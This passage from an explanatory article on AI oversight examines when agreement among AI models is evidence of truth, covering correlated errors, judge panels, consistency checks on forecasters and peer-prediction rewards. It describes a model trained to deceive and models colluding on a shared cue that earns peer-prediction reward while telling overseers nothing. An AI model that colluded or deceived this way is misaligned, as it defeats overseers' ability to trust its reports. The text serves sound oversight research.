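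The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they combined many probes, hoping that some of them detected truth. In the other, they added a second training signal from easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. The second also reintroduces outside input, though only about questions the overseer can already answer.

Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had the correct answers. On a task that no person can check, a method that sorted statements by political leaning would still produce complete and consistent labels, and the overseer might not discover the mistake until she had acted on them.

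## What can an overseer infer when AI models agree?

An overseer who can't check one model's answers can ask other models the same questions and see whether they agree. Huemer's proof about independent witnesses shows that agreement is evidence that an answer is true only if each model has some credibility of its own. This evidence is strongest when the models' mistakes are unrelated, but in practice their mistakes are related.

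Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if mistakes were random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random mistakes. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

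In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared how often models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match 82% of the time by chance. The researchers corrected for this, counted two different wrong answers as disagreement, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

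They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. A judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct.

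Some shared "mistakes" may be faults in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question where four models all answered D but the key listed B. Faulty keys would make models seem to share more errors than they do.

### When copying is the better explanation

Consider again the weak witnesses who each report a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The claim starts with a probability of 0.1, and five independent reports raise it to 0.78. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all the reports come from one source, such as a web page that every model learned from. The probability of five agreeing reports is then

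- 0.8 × 0.6⁵ + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.182 if the claim is true, and
- 0.8 × 0.3⁵ + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.062 if it is false.

Five reports now multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 32, and the probability of the claim rises only to 0.25.

| Agreeing reports | Claim is true, if the reports are independent | Claim is true, with a 20% chance of one source | Reports share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
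| 2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

After the third report, further agreement makes the claim *less* probable. Ten independent witnesses this weak would hardly ever all agree, whereas copies of one report always match, so by the tenth matching report copying is almost certain. Together, the ten reports then support the claim little more than a single report would.

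One dissenting model would make the claim more probable. If all six models report the claim, its probability is 0.22. If five report it and the sixth doesn't, the reports can't all be copies, and the probability is 0.67. This assumes that copying is always exact, which is too simple for language models, but an overseer who suspects a common source should still be wary of perfect agreement.

### Nine judges, two votes

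Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges carry about as much information as

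k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.39, that is 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 2.6.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them (91%). Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings, but an overseer counting votes would still have been far too confident.

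Stronger AI judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are ones they have in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

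Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models, averaging 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models made many more mistakes, so majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached as a panel of three.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains this trade-off. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

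p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26, about the reduction the researchers got by pairing models from different families, brings this down to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% brings it down to 6.8%.

Other panels have done no better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock-market calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with what the market then did. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so their votes were effectively a single vote.

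Even the correlation between pairs can make a panel look safer than it is. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independent models would be. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measured joint failure directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about 5%, which is more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. No vote among the models could have produced a correct answer to those problems, though 17 is a small number from which to estimate the rate.

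### Many ways to be wrong

Agreement is better evidence when models can be wrong in many different ways. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each of 30 competition maths problems. Its most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. Several separately trained models also solved each problem on their own, and the candidate answer that this panel favoured was right on 56.7%, the highest score possible when choosing among the twelve candidates.

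The panel was never unanimous on a wrong answer to those problems. An answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, so unrelated mistakes would almost never coincide. Lewis's witnesses likewise had a huge number of false stories to choose from. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, as does a choice between two debaters, so judges who get it wrong always agree.

Liu's panel agreed on a wrong answer to 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of the questions on a broader test with ten options. Liu attributes the 14% to the fixed list of options, but the science questions also had a fixed list, with only four options each. Shared misconceptions or faulty answer keys seem a more likely explanation.

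Agreement among repeated answers from the same model is weaker evidence still, because the model brings the same misconceptions each time. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from a small model on a medical exam in *Unanimously Wrong*. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a test for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

### What a contradiction proves

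An overseer can also ask a model about a claim and its opposite. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, the claims are that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the overseer knows this without doing any arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, she has proved that they share an error.

If the models accept a false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. On three sets of questions, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but an overseer could prove only 2% to 11% false from contradictions. Training a model to be consistent removes the contradictions first, so passing a consistency check afterwards is weaker evidence that its answers are true.

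Consistency checks are especially tempting for forecasts, which nobody can score until the events happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters by arbitrage, which means making bets that profit whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if that candidate wins. Someone can sell it both bets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents measures the forecaster's inconsistency.

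The researchers used a pricing rule that penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a score of 0.010, which was the threshold for failing. Probabilities of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although the sum of each pair is ten points away from 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

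Paleka and colleagues compared these profits with Brier scores, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Forecasters tended to be more accurate when the profits against them were smaller, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both measures.

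Some checks predicted accuracy far better than others. Comparing the forecasts for an event and its opposite gave a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Checking whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B) gave 0.92 and 0.71. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the first check but fails the second, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. It would fail three of the ten checks, and those three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

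Failing a consistency check proves that better forecasts were available. If a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance and no rain a 60% chance, lowering each by five points reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not it rains. Passing proves much less, since forecasts of 5% for rain and 95% for no rain are as consistent as 45% and 55%. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, the forecaster became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

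*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled related questions consistently. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found contradictions in a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches when they asked it each question separately. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues then trained a model to reconcile the forecasts using the forecaster's written reasoning and the known outcomes of past questions. This removed at least 82% of the inconsistency on each measure and improved the Brier score by 9%. Because it used known outcomes, the training could favor accurate forecasts over others that were equally consistent.

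### Paying models to predict one another

Peer prediction rewards a report for what it reveals about other reports. Researchers developed it to get honest answers from crowds of people, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of the target before and after reading the source. The source earns

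log P(target | source) − log P(target).

This is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure for the two answers. Agreement that the third model expected anyway earns nothing.

Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two models each independently judge it correctly 80% of the time. The table shows the average reward, using base-2 logarithms, if the third model knows how the other two choose their reports.

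| How the two models report | Reports match | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both say what they believe | 68% | 0.10 |
| Both say the opposite of what they believe | 68% | 0.10 |
| Both always say "safe" | 100% | 0 |
| Both follow a shared cue unrelated to the drug | 100% | 1 |

Each row is an equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If one model always says "safe", the other's answers can't help predict what it says, so the other would get no reward for honesty either. The shared cue could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Models that follow this cue get ten times the reward they would get for honesty, but their answers give the overseer no information about the drug.

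Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The theorem assumes that each report depends only on the model's own private answer, which rules out the shared cue. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Even without collusion, if the models had all learned the same myth, each one's answer would predict the others', and they would be well rewarded for repeating it.

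The experiments are promising. Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at distinguishing honest models from deceptive ones when those models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

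In the training experiment, however, only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive. If most of them had given the same false answer, that answer might have earned the highest score.

### Making agreement worth more

Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to make them independent, probably because the companies train on much of the same public text. Different training data should help more, but comparing existing products can't show how much. An overseer could look for models trained on different data, as long as they are accurate enough to be useful.

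Giving the models separate evidence is more dependable. If ten models read the same report of a drug trial, their agreement shows at most that they read it correctly. If the drug was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, and such trials give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the overseer shouldn't be more than 90% confident in the result, however many models agree. A second trial by an unconnected team would raise this to about 99% if it reached the same result.

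An overseer can also test an agreed answer by looking for evidence against it. Wang and colleagues had their medical model search for documents that contradicted its unanimous answers, then answer again. The model abandoned 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. If we round those rates to 20% and 4%, an answer that had a 13% chance of being wrong has a 44% chance if the model abandons it, and still has an 11% chance if the model keeps it.

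An overseer who wants to count the models' answers as separate evidence should also collect them before the models see one another's answers. Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. When the judges in a group were all alike, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in mixed groups, so discussion isn't always harmful.

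Finally, she can occasionally score the models against known outcomes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. If unanimous verdicts are wrong 9% of the time, as in Kohli's panel, checking 32 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the judges were independent, she would expect about one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts. The questions she checks have to resemble the ones she can't. This is easiest to arrange with forecasts, because some come due every week.
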